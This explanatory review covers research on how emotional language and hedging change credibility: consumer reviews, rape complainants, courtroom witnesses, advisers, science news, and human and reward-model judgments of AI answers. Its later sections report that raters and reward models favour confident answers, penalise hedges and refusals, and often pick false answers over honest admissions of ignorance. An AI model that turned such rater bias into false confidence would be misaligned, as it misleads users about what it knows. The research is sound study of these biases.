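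If readers use emotion to judge how carefully someone has thought, two unpleasant emotions could have different effects. Yin, Bond and Zhang (2014), in *Anxious or Angry?*, gave 78 students complaints about online shops, such as one about a camera that was weeks late. Some complaints opened with a sentence about the anxiety the seller had caused, some with one about anger, and some with neither.

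Students did not rate the complaints without an emotional opening as more helpful. Those complaints scored 7.00 out of 9, compared with 7.57 for complaints that opened with a single anxious sentence. The angry complaints scored 7.23, but that difference from 7.00 could be due to chance. Students also thought the anxious writers had put more thought into their reviews than the angry writers had.

Stronger anger lowers ratings. In *Anger in Consumer Reviews*, Yin, Bond and Zhang describe six experiments with similar complaints. In the first, adding "I am a little bit angry" made no clear difference, but adding both "I feel so mad!" and "Let me tell you: I'm very angry!" lowered helpfulness ratings from 6.75 to 6.08 out of 9. In the third, with 153 students, a stronger version of the angry text lowered ratings from 7.05 to 6.19. The students' belief that angry reviewers were less rational could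 explain the drop.

But the same anger made the complaints more damaging. In the third experiment, it lowered students' opinion of the shop from 2.60 to 2.14 out of 9. In the second, 58 students chose between two shops that each had two good reviews and one complaint. Only 21 chose the shop with the angry complaint, even though the students rated that shop's reviews as less helpful.

The researchers suggest that these effects come from two separate processes. Readers reason that an angry person is probably not thinking clearly, so they mark the review down. The anger also gives them a bad impression of the shop, whether or not they trust the reviewer.

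To test whether marking down an angry review takes some thought, researchers asked some people to keep a seven-digit number in mind while reading. People with no number or only one digit to remember rated the angry review less helpful than the other one (6.95 against 7.52). Those with seven digits rated the two about equally (7.26 against 7.33). Anger worsened opinions of the shop in both groups. The helpfulness ratings fit the idea that marking down an angry review takes thought, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. In one of the six experiments, anger had no effect on how helpful people found the review.

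This research and the 2020 health forum experiment both show a gap between how people rate a text and how much it influences them. Anger lowered helpfulness ratings but made readers think worse of the shop, while in the forum experiment, praise lowered credibility ratings and left opinions of the drug roughly unchanged. Quality ratings are therefore a poor guide for developers who want to know whether emotional text sways people.

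### Distressed and composed witnesses

People can seem less credible when they describe a traumatic event without showing emotion. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 experiments with 3,128 participants, including police officers, judges, members of the public and mock jurors. On average, participants found a visibly distressed complainant more credible than one who kept her emotions under control. The effect was small to moderate.

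The professionals were as susceptible as potential jurors. It also made no clear difference whether participants watched the complainant or read about her. The researchers found it unlikely that the effect exists only because journals prefer to publish positive results.

A witness can cry while describing an assault in flat, factual sentences, or use emotional words in a steady voice. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how people judge a person's composure than of how they judge a written style. They do show that people don't always believe whoever shows the least emotion.

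The kind of emotion matters. According to the University of Queensland's *Emotional rape victims seen as more believable* (2019), distressed complainants also seemed more credible than those who showed other emotions. But distress is not related to honesty or accuracy, and many complainants do not become distressed when they give evidence, so someone who relies on it will tend to disbelieve truthful people who stay calm.

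### What readers expect from a speaker

Language expectancy theory offers one explanation for why emotion helps in some settings and hurts in others. According to the theory, people have expectations about how a given kind of speaker should talk in a given setting. Speakers become less persuasive when they violate these expectations in an unwelcome way, but can become more persuasive when the violation is welcome. Michael Burgoon and colleagues, whom König and Jucks quote, add that highly credible speakers have a "wide bandwidth" of styles to choose from, while less credible speakers have to stay within narrower limits.

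The consumer reviews fit the basic idea well, and Rocklage and Fazio measured expectations instead of assuming them. They asked people which adjectives they would expect in a review of a very good product. People chose more emotional words for films and music than for microwaves and blenders. People also found emotional reviews of appliances more surprising than calm ones, while the reverse was true for films and music. In each case, people trusted the more surprising kind of review less.

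The results for witnesses fit too. People tend to expect visible emotion from victims. *The Impact of Child Witness Demeanor on Perceived Credibility and Trial Outcome* (1998) asked how a sexually abused child would react on first facing the defendant in court, and the most common answers included crying, fear and confusion. *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility* (Hackett, Day and Mohr, 2008) tested the idea more directly. It found that a rape victim's emotional expressiveness had no overall effect on perceived credibility, but that its effect depended on what the observer had expected.

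The theory is plausible for the health forum but untested, because nobody asked the students what tone they expected. König and Jucks suggest that the woman's neutral question may have called for a neutral answer. If so, an anxious or excited question might make an emotional answer more acceptable, but neither experiment varied the question.

The bandwidth claim, that credible speakers have more freedom in how they express themselves, has less support. It implies that a scientist can show more enthusiasm than a lobbyist before losing credibility, as König and Jucks predicted in 2019. They found the opposite. Enthusiasm lowered the scientist's integrity rating from 4.79 to 4.28 and his benevolence rating from 4.50 to 3.93, while the lobbyist's ratings barely changed. König and Jucks explain this by saying that people expect scientists to be objective and lobbyists to promote something. That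 explanation is consistent with the basic idea of expectations, but not with the bandwidth claim.

This result is tentative. Of the five ratings, only integrity and benevolence showed a difference between the scientist and the lobbyist, and the statistical evidence for both was modest. Enthusiasm reduced the credibility of the message about equally for both men. Students rated the lobbyist as no less expert or credible than the scientist overall, so the experiment may not have compared a high-credibility speaker with a low-credibility one. In the 2020 experiment, Becker's employer made no clear difference to the effect of positive language.

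Rocklage and Fazio seem to have found better support for bandwidth. They told 202 people that a reviewer of a rock album or a programming book was either anonymous or an expert who had written for a leading magazine for 20 years. For the programming book, each extra point on the nine-point emotion scale reduced trust by 0.24 points when the reviewer was anonymous and by 0.15 points when the reviewer was an expert.

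However, expertise also reduced the benefit of emotion for the rock album, from 0.23 points to 0.14. A simpler explanation is that people rely less on tone when they know something more useful about the writer. Giving experts more freedom to be emotional would not obviously explain why they gained less from it.

Anger is harder for the theory to explain. Yin and colleagues note that it is the most common emotion in negative reviews, so readers should not find it very surprising. Readers still rate very angry reviews as less helpful, apparently because they doubt the writer's reasoning. Expected emotion can therefore count against a writer. The theory can accommodate this if readers expect anger but don't welcome it, but then it needs a separate account of which emotions are welcome.

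Readers seem to care whether the emotion fits the situation and what it suggests about the writer. Enthusiasm for a drug suggests a sales pitch, while anxiety about a missing parcel suggests care. Neither consideration gives emotionally muted language a general advantage.

### Why votes on AI answers can go the other way

The health forum experiments and the votes on AI answers are compatible, partly because they measure different things. König and Jucks asked whether a message was believable and whether its author seemed manipulative. Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose the better answer, and a cheerful answer can win that vote even if it loses some credibility. The 2020 experiment suggests such a split, since positive language clearly reduced Becker's credibility but not his likability.

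The author also matters. Becker has a job, a field and perhaps something to sell, so readers have reason to ask why he is so excited. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on anonymous answers and may be less likely to suspect a motive. This is a guess, because none of these experiments showed readers the same text under both a human name and an AI label.

Becker's emotion also has a different target from the friendliness and empathy that often win votes for AI answers, which are mostly directed at the user. He is thrilled by brain scans and full of admiration for a drug study, but he shows little warmth towards the person he is answering. When a mother writes that her son is struggling at school and might have to repeat a year, neither version of his reply offers any sympathy. The forum experiments can't show whether that kind of warmth would have made Becker more or less credible.

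The designs differ too. König and Jucks assigned tone at random, so they can show that the added phrases caused the lower ratings, but only for two highly emotional posts. The Chatbot Arena votes cover thousands of conversations but show only a correlation. The students also judged a reply to a stranger, while visitors to Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own questions. Adding "simply groundbreaking!" to a finished answer could therefore make it less credible, even on a site where cheerful answers usually win.

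## Hedged answers in people's votes on AI systems

In votes on AI systems, answers that express uncertainty often lose to more direct ones. Most of the penalty seems to fall on answers that leave the question open. The evidence that people dislike words such as "probably" is much weaker, because few studies distinguish answers that hedge from answers that leave the question open.

### Four kinds of cautious answer

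Four kinds of answer are easy to confuse in vote data, because each of them stops short of a flat yes or no:

- Stating real uncertainty: Someone asks whether the mushroom in a photo is safe to eat. The chatbot replies that it is probably a chanterelle but could be a poisonous lookalike.
- Saying that the answer depends on circumstances: Someone asks whether to fix their mortgage rate. "Yes if you couldn't afford higher payments, no if you plan to sell next year" expresses no doubt. It gives two firm answers, and the user knows which one applies.
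- Staying balanced on a contested value question: Someone asks whether 16-year-olds should vote. The chatbot sets out the main arguments on each side without choosing one, and may be certain about all the facts involved.
- Refusing: Someone asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, and the chatbot replies, "I can't help with that."

"I don't know" falls between uncertainty and refusal. It reports uncertainty honestly, but gives the user nothing to act on.

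Raters have different reasons to like or dislike each kind. Someone who votes against the mushroom answer because of its "probably" is rewarding a dangerous guess, while someone who votes against a refusal may just want help. Yet researchers often group these kinds together. For example, a scoring prompt reproduced in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists both refusals to answer and words like "probably" as indicators of uncertainty. It gives "I don't know" a score of 3 out of 5, the same as a confident answer with minor errors.

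### Two early studies

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive AI answers were by giving the models instructions that raters could not see. One instruction told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

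One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. Assertiveness and quality correlated strongly (0.68). Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality ratings, while the assertive instruction raised ratings only slightly. Hosking and colleagues note that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive.

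Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves for each type of error and found many factual errors that crowdworkers had missed. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without style instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

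However, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, in addition to changing the wording. The main error counts exclude refusals, but refusals may still have contributed to the correlation with quality. An instruction to be "defensive" and act unfamiliar with a topic is also a poor model of an expert who says "probably" when the evidence is mixed.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar bias in data that developers had used for training. They counted phrases that express uncertainty ("weakeners") and certainty ("strengtheners") in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF.

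Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so texts with weakeners were chosen about 47% of the time. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so texts with strengtheners were chosen about 48% of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

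Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Raters seem to like a plain statement such as "It's Nouakchott" at least as much as "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott". The bias is small, though, and you can't tell a careful hedge from a confused "I'm not sure what you mean" by counting phrases. One of the four datasets is labelled "synthetic", so some of its preferences may not come from people.

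### Uncertainty and confidence in larger datasets

Later work covers more datasets and distinguishes between some kinds of caution. The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's predicted win rate, for answers of equal length, in Movva and colleagues' analysis. A change of −14 points means a win rate of about 43%. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety-focused preference dataset.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) |
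|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedged, tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
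| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |

The features for HH-RLHF and PRISM describe responses that express uncertainty instead of answering. The Chatbot Arena figure is harder to interpret because Movva and colleagues estimated each feature's effect separately, so some of the 21 points could come from refusals, which often contain disclaimers.

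The penalty seems to disappear when a cautious answer still answers the question. Saying "it depends" made almost no difference in Community Alignment, and hedged language gained 3 points in PKU-SafeRLHF. That gain may be due to chance, since only 7 of the 16 features in that dataset had a statistically significant effect.

The Reddit figure shows what readers reward in human advice, and it is smaller than the penalties for evasive AI answers.

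*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that human raters disfavoured answers that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes "rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", while three AI judges favoured them. The raters did not necessarily prefer hedged answers, because an answer can confidently advise someone to embrace uncertainty.

Findeis and colleagues scored confidence, admitted uncertainty and refusal as separate traits. The table gives win rates calculated as before, with strength in brackets.

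| Answer with more of the trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes confident statements | 65% (0.06) | 62% (0.10) | 61% (0.10) |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | 53% (0.01) | 41% (−0.05) | 48% (−0.01) |
| Refuses to answer | 59% (0.01) | 13% (−0.05) | 34% (−0.05) |

Confident statements won in all three datasets, but Chatbot Arena was the only one where admissions of uncertainty clearly lost. An answer can contain both, such as a firm statement that an ankle needs an X-ray and an admission that nobody can rule out a fracture without one. Confidence about facts also differs from taking sides, which PRISM's participants tended to mark down.

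Refusals could explain the whole penalty for uncertainty on Chatbot Arena. In about 2,700 of 10,000 pairs, one answer admitted more uncertainty than the other, and the more uncertain answer lost by about 490 votes. In about 700 pairs, only one answer was a refusal, and the refusal lost by 525 votes. If the AI labeller counted every refusal as an admission of limitations, the more uncertain answer won about 51% of the remaining 2,000 pairs. Under the same assumption, it won about 60% in PRISM.

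These cases are extreme, because some refusals express no uncertainty. But they show that the overall figures could come from voters who don't mind uncertainty at all, as long as they get an answer.

The labels for confidence are also not very reliable. When the two researchers who labelled pairs by hand both thought confidence was relevant, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. Two AI labellers disagreed even more about GPT-5.1. Its strength score for confident statements, relative to GPT-4o, was −0.12 using labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 using labels from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two labellers may have read GPT-5.1's short, plain statements differently.

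Annotators can agree more often about certainty if they are screened first. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) selected annotators who had judged certainty accurately in a trial. The annotators then matched the agreed label 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language.

### Are hedged answers less informative or less often correct?

Voters could have two good reasons to prefer direct answers. Hedged answers may contain less information, and they may be wrong more often.

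Good evidence supports the first explanation, at least when the hedge replaces an answer. In the same study, Hosking and colleagues tested how ten types of error affected overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings more than any other type, including factual errors.

Raters may also dislike vagueness, which can occur without hedging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most human raters preferred an answer with specific technical details to a vague but fairly assertive one that listed broad topics. If hedged answers are often vague as well, raters who prefer detail can appear to be voting against hedging.

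The second explanation has some support. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 four-option multiple-choice questions, often prompting them to express their confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. If a confident answer and an uncertain one were independently correct at these rates, the confident one would be right in about 71% of the cases where exactly one was right. A rater who could not check the facts would therefore do better to choose the confident answer.

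But correctness cannot explain all the results. Hosking and colleagues found that cautious answers contained fewer factual errors but still received lower ratings. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so a preference for accuracy probably explains little of the penalty in their analysis.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people are told that an answer is false, or can at least notice that it is. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), participants saw pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know about. In one answer of each pair, the model admitted that it might not know, and in the other it gave false information. Participants were told this in the instructions before they chose.

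The false answer won 69.6% of 355 choices. In a second experiment, participants also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. The false answer still won 68% of 400 choices. Participants who had chosen it judged the sentence correctly 85% of the time, so most were probably not fooled.

It is unclear why participants chose the false answer. They picked the answer they "prefer", which may not be the one they would use, and they may have found a false story more interesting than an apology. The samples were also small, with 71 and 80 people who each made five choices. In the second experiment, the preference for the false answer came mostly from people with a bachelor's degree, while the few participants with other levels of education usually chose the honest answer.

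A larger experiment found a similar pattern. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 AI responses. Some responses were correct, some contained deliberate falsehoods, and most participants also saw refusals. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write correct and false answers to the same questions, keeping topic and format similar.

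Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than correct ones. Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the available information was conflicting, raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

Both experiments compare a false answer with no answer. The results suggest that people want an answer badly enough to accept a doubtful one, which fits the first explanation better than the second. They do not show that people prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "It's probably Nouakchott".

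### The same answer with and without a hedge

Researchers could test that preference by adding "probably" to a finished answer and changing nothing else. This would weaken the claim but leave the detail the same and the length almost the same.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used this design, but with reward models as the judges. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", followed by the same answer. They argue that a judge who can tell right from wrong should rank the four possible answers like this:

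1. Correct and direct
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

Direct answers are better when they are correct, but a wrong answer is better hedged because the hedge at least warns the reader. All five reward models still preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the correct answers, the models' accuracy at identifying them fell by an average of 22.6%.

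This is good evidence that reward models are biased against hedging, but only indirect evidence about people. If raters reject hedged answers because those answers are usually unhelpful, a reward model could learn to penalise the hedge itself, even if no rater did.

In a study with human participants, Zhou and colleagues also held content fixed but measured reliance instead of preference. They asked 25 people about obscure capital cities and showed them only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. About 90% relied on the agent after a strengthener, and about 90% chose to look the answer up after a weakener. Plain openings such as "The answer is..." led to about as much reliance as strengtheners.

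The other studies of human raters described here either analyse existing answers or change the content along with the confidence, so they cannot show that voters penalise a hedge when everything else is equal.

### Trust and reliance

A hedge may be meant to stop people from acting on a wrong answer, and it can succeed even if they vote against the hedged answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice to act. Less reliance is better when the answer is wrong and worse when it is right.

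Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in an AI system and their reliance on it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and task accuracy. People can rely on a system less and still make better decisions if they mostly stop relying on its wrong answers, which helps reconcile these results.

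Zhou and colleagues tested how people learn when to rely on an AI agent's answers. For each of 50 questions about capital cities, participants chose whether to rely on the agent's answer or look it up, then found out whether they had made the right decision. They earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. Half the agent's answers were wrong, so always relying on it would give a total of zero.

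The researchers gave three groups of 25 people different versions of the agent:

- Calibrated: The agent sounded sure when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time.
- Overconfident: The agent sounded sure about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants were right 76% of the time in those rounds. They reached only 86% in the remaining 30, although the agent's confidence was now accurate.
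- Underconfident: The agent sounded unsure about five correct answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants were right 66% of the time at first but 98% afterwards.

Unnecessary hedges therefore did more damage at first, but the damage from false confidence lasted longer. The accuracy figures may be slightly high because the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to filter out people who weren't trying.

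People do not seem to give an AI system credit for caution automatically. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated the answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never refused. The researchers had expected that refusing might make the system seem more careful and its other answers more believable. People with a strong need for definite answers also rated the refusing systems more negatively overall, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

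People's comments about uncertainty can also differ from their votes. In the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted not knowing something, even though most choices went to the false answer.

Feedback may explain why people used hedges so well in the capital-city game. After every round, participants learned whether the agent's confidence was justified, and they lost points when they trusted it wrongly. Chatbot Arena doesn't show visitors whether either answer was correct, so visitors may never learn that they rewarded false confidence.

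## Hedging in experiments on witnesses, advisers and science news

People think less of witnesses who hedge and falter throughout their testimony, and of advisers who begin with "I am not sure". They rarely think less of an adviser or scientist who explains how uncertain a particular forecast or figure is, especially if the explanation uses numbers. In science news, the riskiest hedges are vague warnings that a figure may be wrong and reports that experts disagree.

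Most of these experiments assign the wording at random and keep the underlying claim the same, so, unlike votes on AI answers, they can show how a hedge changes a rating.

### Powerless speech in court

In the 1970s the linguist Robin Lakoff argued that American society teaches women to speak in ways that make them sound unsure. Her examples included hedges such as "sort of", tag questions such as "it's cold, isn't it?", a rising tone at the end of statements, and intensifiers such as "so".

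The anthropologist William O'Barr and colleagues studied how witnesses speak, using more than 150 hours of tape from a summer of criminal trials in North Carolina (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978, *Power of Language*). O'Barr came to think that the style Lakoff had described was better explained by social status than by gender. Women with professional standing used few of its features, while men with little standing used many, so he called the style "powerless" speech.

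Bonnie Erickson, O'Barr and colleagues (1978) then tested how the style affects an audience. They prepared two versions of a witness's testimony that contained the same evidence. The powerless version had many hedges, hesitations such as "um", intensifiers and questioning intonations, and the powerful version had few. Some students heard the testimony and others read it, and the witness was either a man or a woman. Students found the witness more credible and attractive in the powerful version.

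This shows that the style as a whole counts against the speaker, but not that hedges are the reason. The style also includes intensifiers, which are closer to the opposite of hedges because they strengthen a claim. It includes hesitations too, but someone who says "um" may be struggling to find a word without doubting the facts.

Lawrence Hosman and other communication researchers later studied these features separately. In a mock trial described in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), speakers seemed most authoritative and attractive when they used few hedges and few hesitations. In *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the effect of hedges on a speaker's apparent authority depended on the speaker's expertise. With hesitations, expertise instead influenced how much the speaker persuaded listeners of the message.

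Kevin Blankenship and Traci Craig (2007) found that tag questions made a source with low credibility less persuasive, but led people to consider a credible source's arguments more carefully.

Edited text rarely contains "um" or a questioning tone. The courtroom experiments therefore probably overstate how much a written "probably" would cost.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

One explanation for the penalty is the confidence heuristic, in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested this with two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. College students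 tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. In the second and third, an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

Preferring the more confident adviser can be reasonable. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall before anyone looks into it. Anna studies it and says there is a 90% chance that it will rise. Ben says there is a 60% chance that it will fall. If both are calibrated and they use independent evidence, a listener can multiply their odds:

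odds of a rise = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%, so the listener should side with Anna. But suppose Anna is overconfident, and is right only 60% of the time when she says 90%:

odds of a rise = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1

The stock is now as likely to fall as to rise, and a listener who sides with Anna because she sounds surer gains nothing.

The heuristic therefore works only if people who sound surer are right more often. Speakers also need to mean similar things by similar words and have little to gain from exaggerating. Even then, confidence is most useful when the listener has no better evidence, such as a record of the speaker's past predictions.

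In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, 634 people each tried to recognise faces in 16 line-ups and reported their confidence as a number, on a verbal scale or in their own words. Confidence predicted accuracy even when people used their own words, so an eyewitness's ordinary hedge, such as "I think that's him", can indicate how likely the identification is to be correct.

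Other people can raise a witness's confidence without making the witness more accurate. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a witness might hesitate, then hear from an officer that the witness clearly picked the right person. The witness sounds surer the next time someone asks, and the jury at trial sees only the inflated confidence.

### When a confident witness is wrong

A single mistake can reveal a lot about a confident speaker. Suppose a listener thinks Anna is equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident. When she says 90%, she will be wrong 10% of the time if she is calibrated, and 40% of the time if she is overconfident. After one wrong prediction, the probability that she is overconfident is:

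0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

A wrong prediction from Ben should matter much less. He claimed to be only 60% sure, so listeners should expect him to be wrong four times in ten.

People seem to discount a witness's confidence once they learn it was misplaced. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in two experiments that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. The Psychologist describes one of these experiments, in which two witnesses testified about a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

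MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Participants favoured witnesses who seemed to know when they were likely to be right. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers conclude that credibility depends on whether a source had good reason to believe what they said. By this standard, a witness who confidently identifies the wrong man might deserve little blame if he is the culprit's identical twin.

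Hedging can protect institutions in the same way. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this with 800 people, using a made-up announcement in which a public health authority said a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with heart muscle inflammation. When the evidence later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had acknowledged uncertainty at the start.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. When people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had first stated, their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty. Conveying uncertainty did not necessarily lower trust at first.

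Ratings collected straight after someone reads a text, like votes on Chatbot Arena, miss this benefit.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether people react differently to an adviser who expresses personal uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win") and one who gives the probability of an outcome ("The home team has a 70% chance of winning"). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, and made their own forecast. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

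Participants rated advisers who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When they chose directly between advisers, most leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

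The one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably" to the advice. This is hard to explain with a simple rule about hedges, because "probably" describes the event and not the adviser. Participants may have felt that the adviser was backing away from a confident claim.

Stating uncertainty can also make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value), although the difference was not always statistically significant.

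These results seem to conflict with those of Price and Stone, whose students preferred the adviser with more extreme estimates. But both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, so the students may have taken a more extreme number as a sign of better information. Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with advice that sounded certain. Most people know that nobody can be certain who will win a match, so sounding certain may have seemed foolish.

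How people judge an adviser's confidence also depends on the rater. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was fairly certain.

Grammar may have a similar effect. The title of a 2024 paper, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”*, states its main finding. The paper compares two ways of sounding sure, so it does not show that "It is uncertain" is more credible than "I am uncertain".

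Hedging in a forecast is easy to justify because nobody knows the future. Hedging about a fact that someone knows or could have counted, such as how many people were out of work last spring, could look like ignorance or carelessness.

### Caveats in science news

In science news, hedging about facts often does no harm and sometimes helps. Jakob Jensen (2008) gave 601 students news stories about cancer research that either included or omitted the studies' limitations. Gustafson and Rice report in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) that these caveats made scientists and journalists seem more trustworthy, without changing how expert they seemed. Readers may therefore take a caveat as a sign of honesty more than of skill.

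*Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a larger study by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, found a different benefit. It used four news stories and had 1,082 participants. Those who read the hedged versions were less fatalistic about cancer. According to Gustafson and Rice, the caveats did not affect scepticism towards medicine.

Jensen's caveats were whole statements about a study's weaknesses. Mayweg-Paus and Jucks instead varied the wording of the claims in an online health article, using "is presumably similar" in one version and "is similar" in the other. According to König and Jucks, readers of the tentative version accepted the information more and thought about it more deeply.

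Not every study finds such a benefit. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, cite one in which words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no more or less credible. Small hedges like these seem fairly safe in science writing, but there is little evidence that they improve ratings.

### Ranges and vague warnings

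The most detailed evidence on hedged facts comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, everyone read an estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group read nothing more, and each of the others also read one of these additions:

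- Numerical: A range, from a minimum of 1,413,000 to a maximum of 1,555,000.
- Verbal: A statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

The table combines the first four experiments and gives Cohen's d for the difference from the version without uncertainty. The difference marked with an asterisk could easily be due to chance.

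| Rating | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03* | −0.21 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number about as much as enthusiasm lowered message credibility in the first health forum experiment. It lowered trust in the people behind the number much less (d = 0.21). A rating of their trustworthiness without the hedge would be higher than one with the hedge only about 56% of the time.

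Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because an uncertain estimate is less reliable than an exact one. The verbal statement lowers trust much more than the range does, likely in part because "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess the size of the error, while a range sets limits on it.

Readers responded more to the form of a hedge than to the amount of uncertainty it described, even when they knew the size of the error. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had no clear effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Trust was slightly higher with the smaller uncertainty than with the original, but no lower with the larger one.

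The third experiment compared seven ways of hedging the claim that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range from 17,000 to 215,000 did not clearly reduce trust in the figure. Giving the range without the central estimate did reduce trust, and so did writing "±99,000". The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not notice any uncertainty.

The researchers published their plan for the fourth experiment in advance and used a national sample of about 1,050 people. The topic was migration, which is more divisive in the UK. Saying explicitly in words that the number was uncertain again lowered trust in it (d = 0.42), while giving a range did not clearly lower it. Trust in the civil servants who produced the number barely changed.

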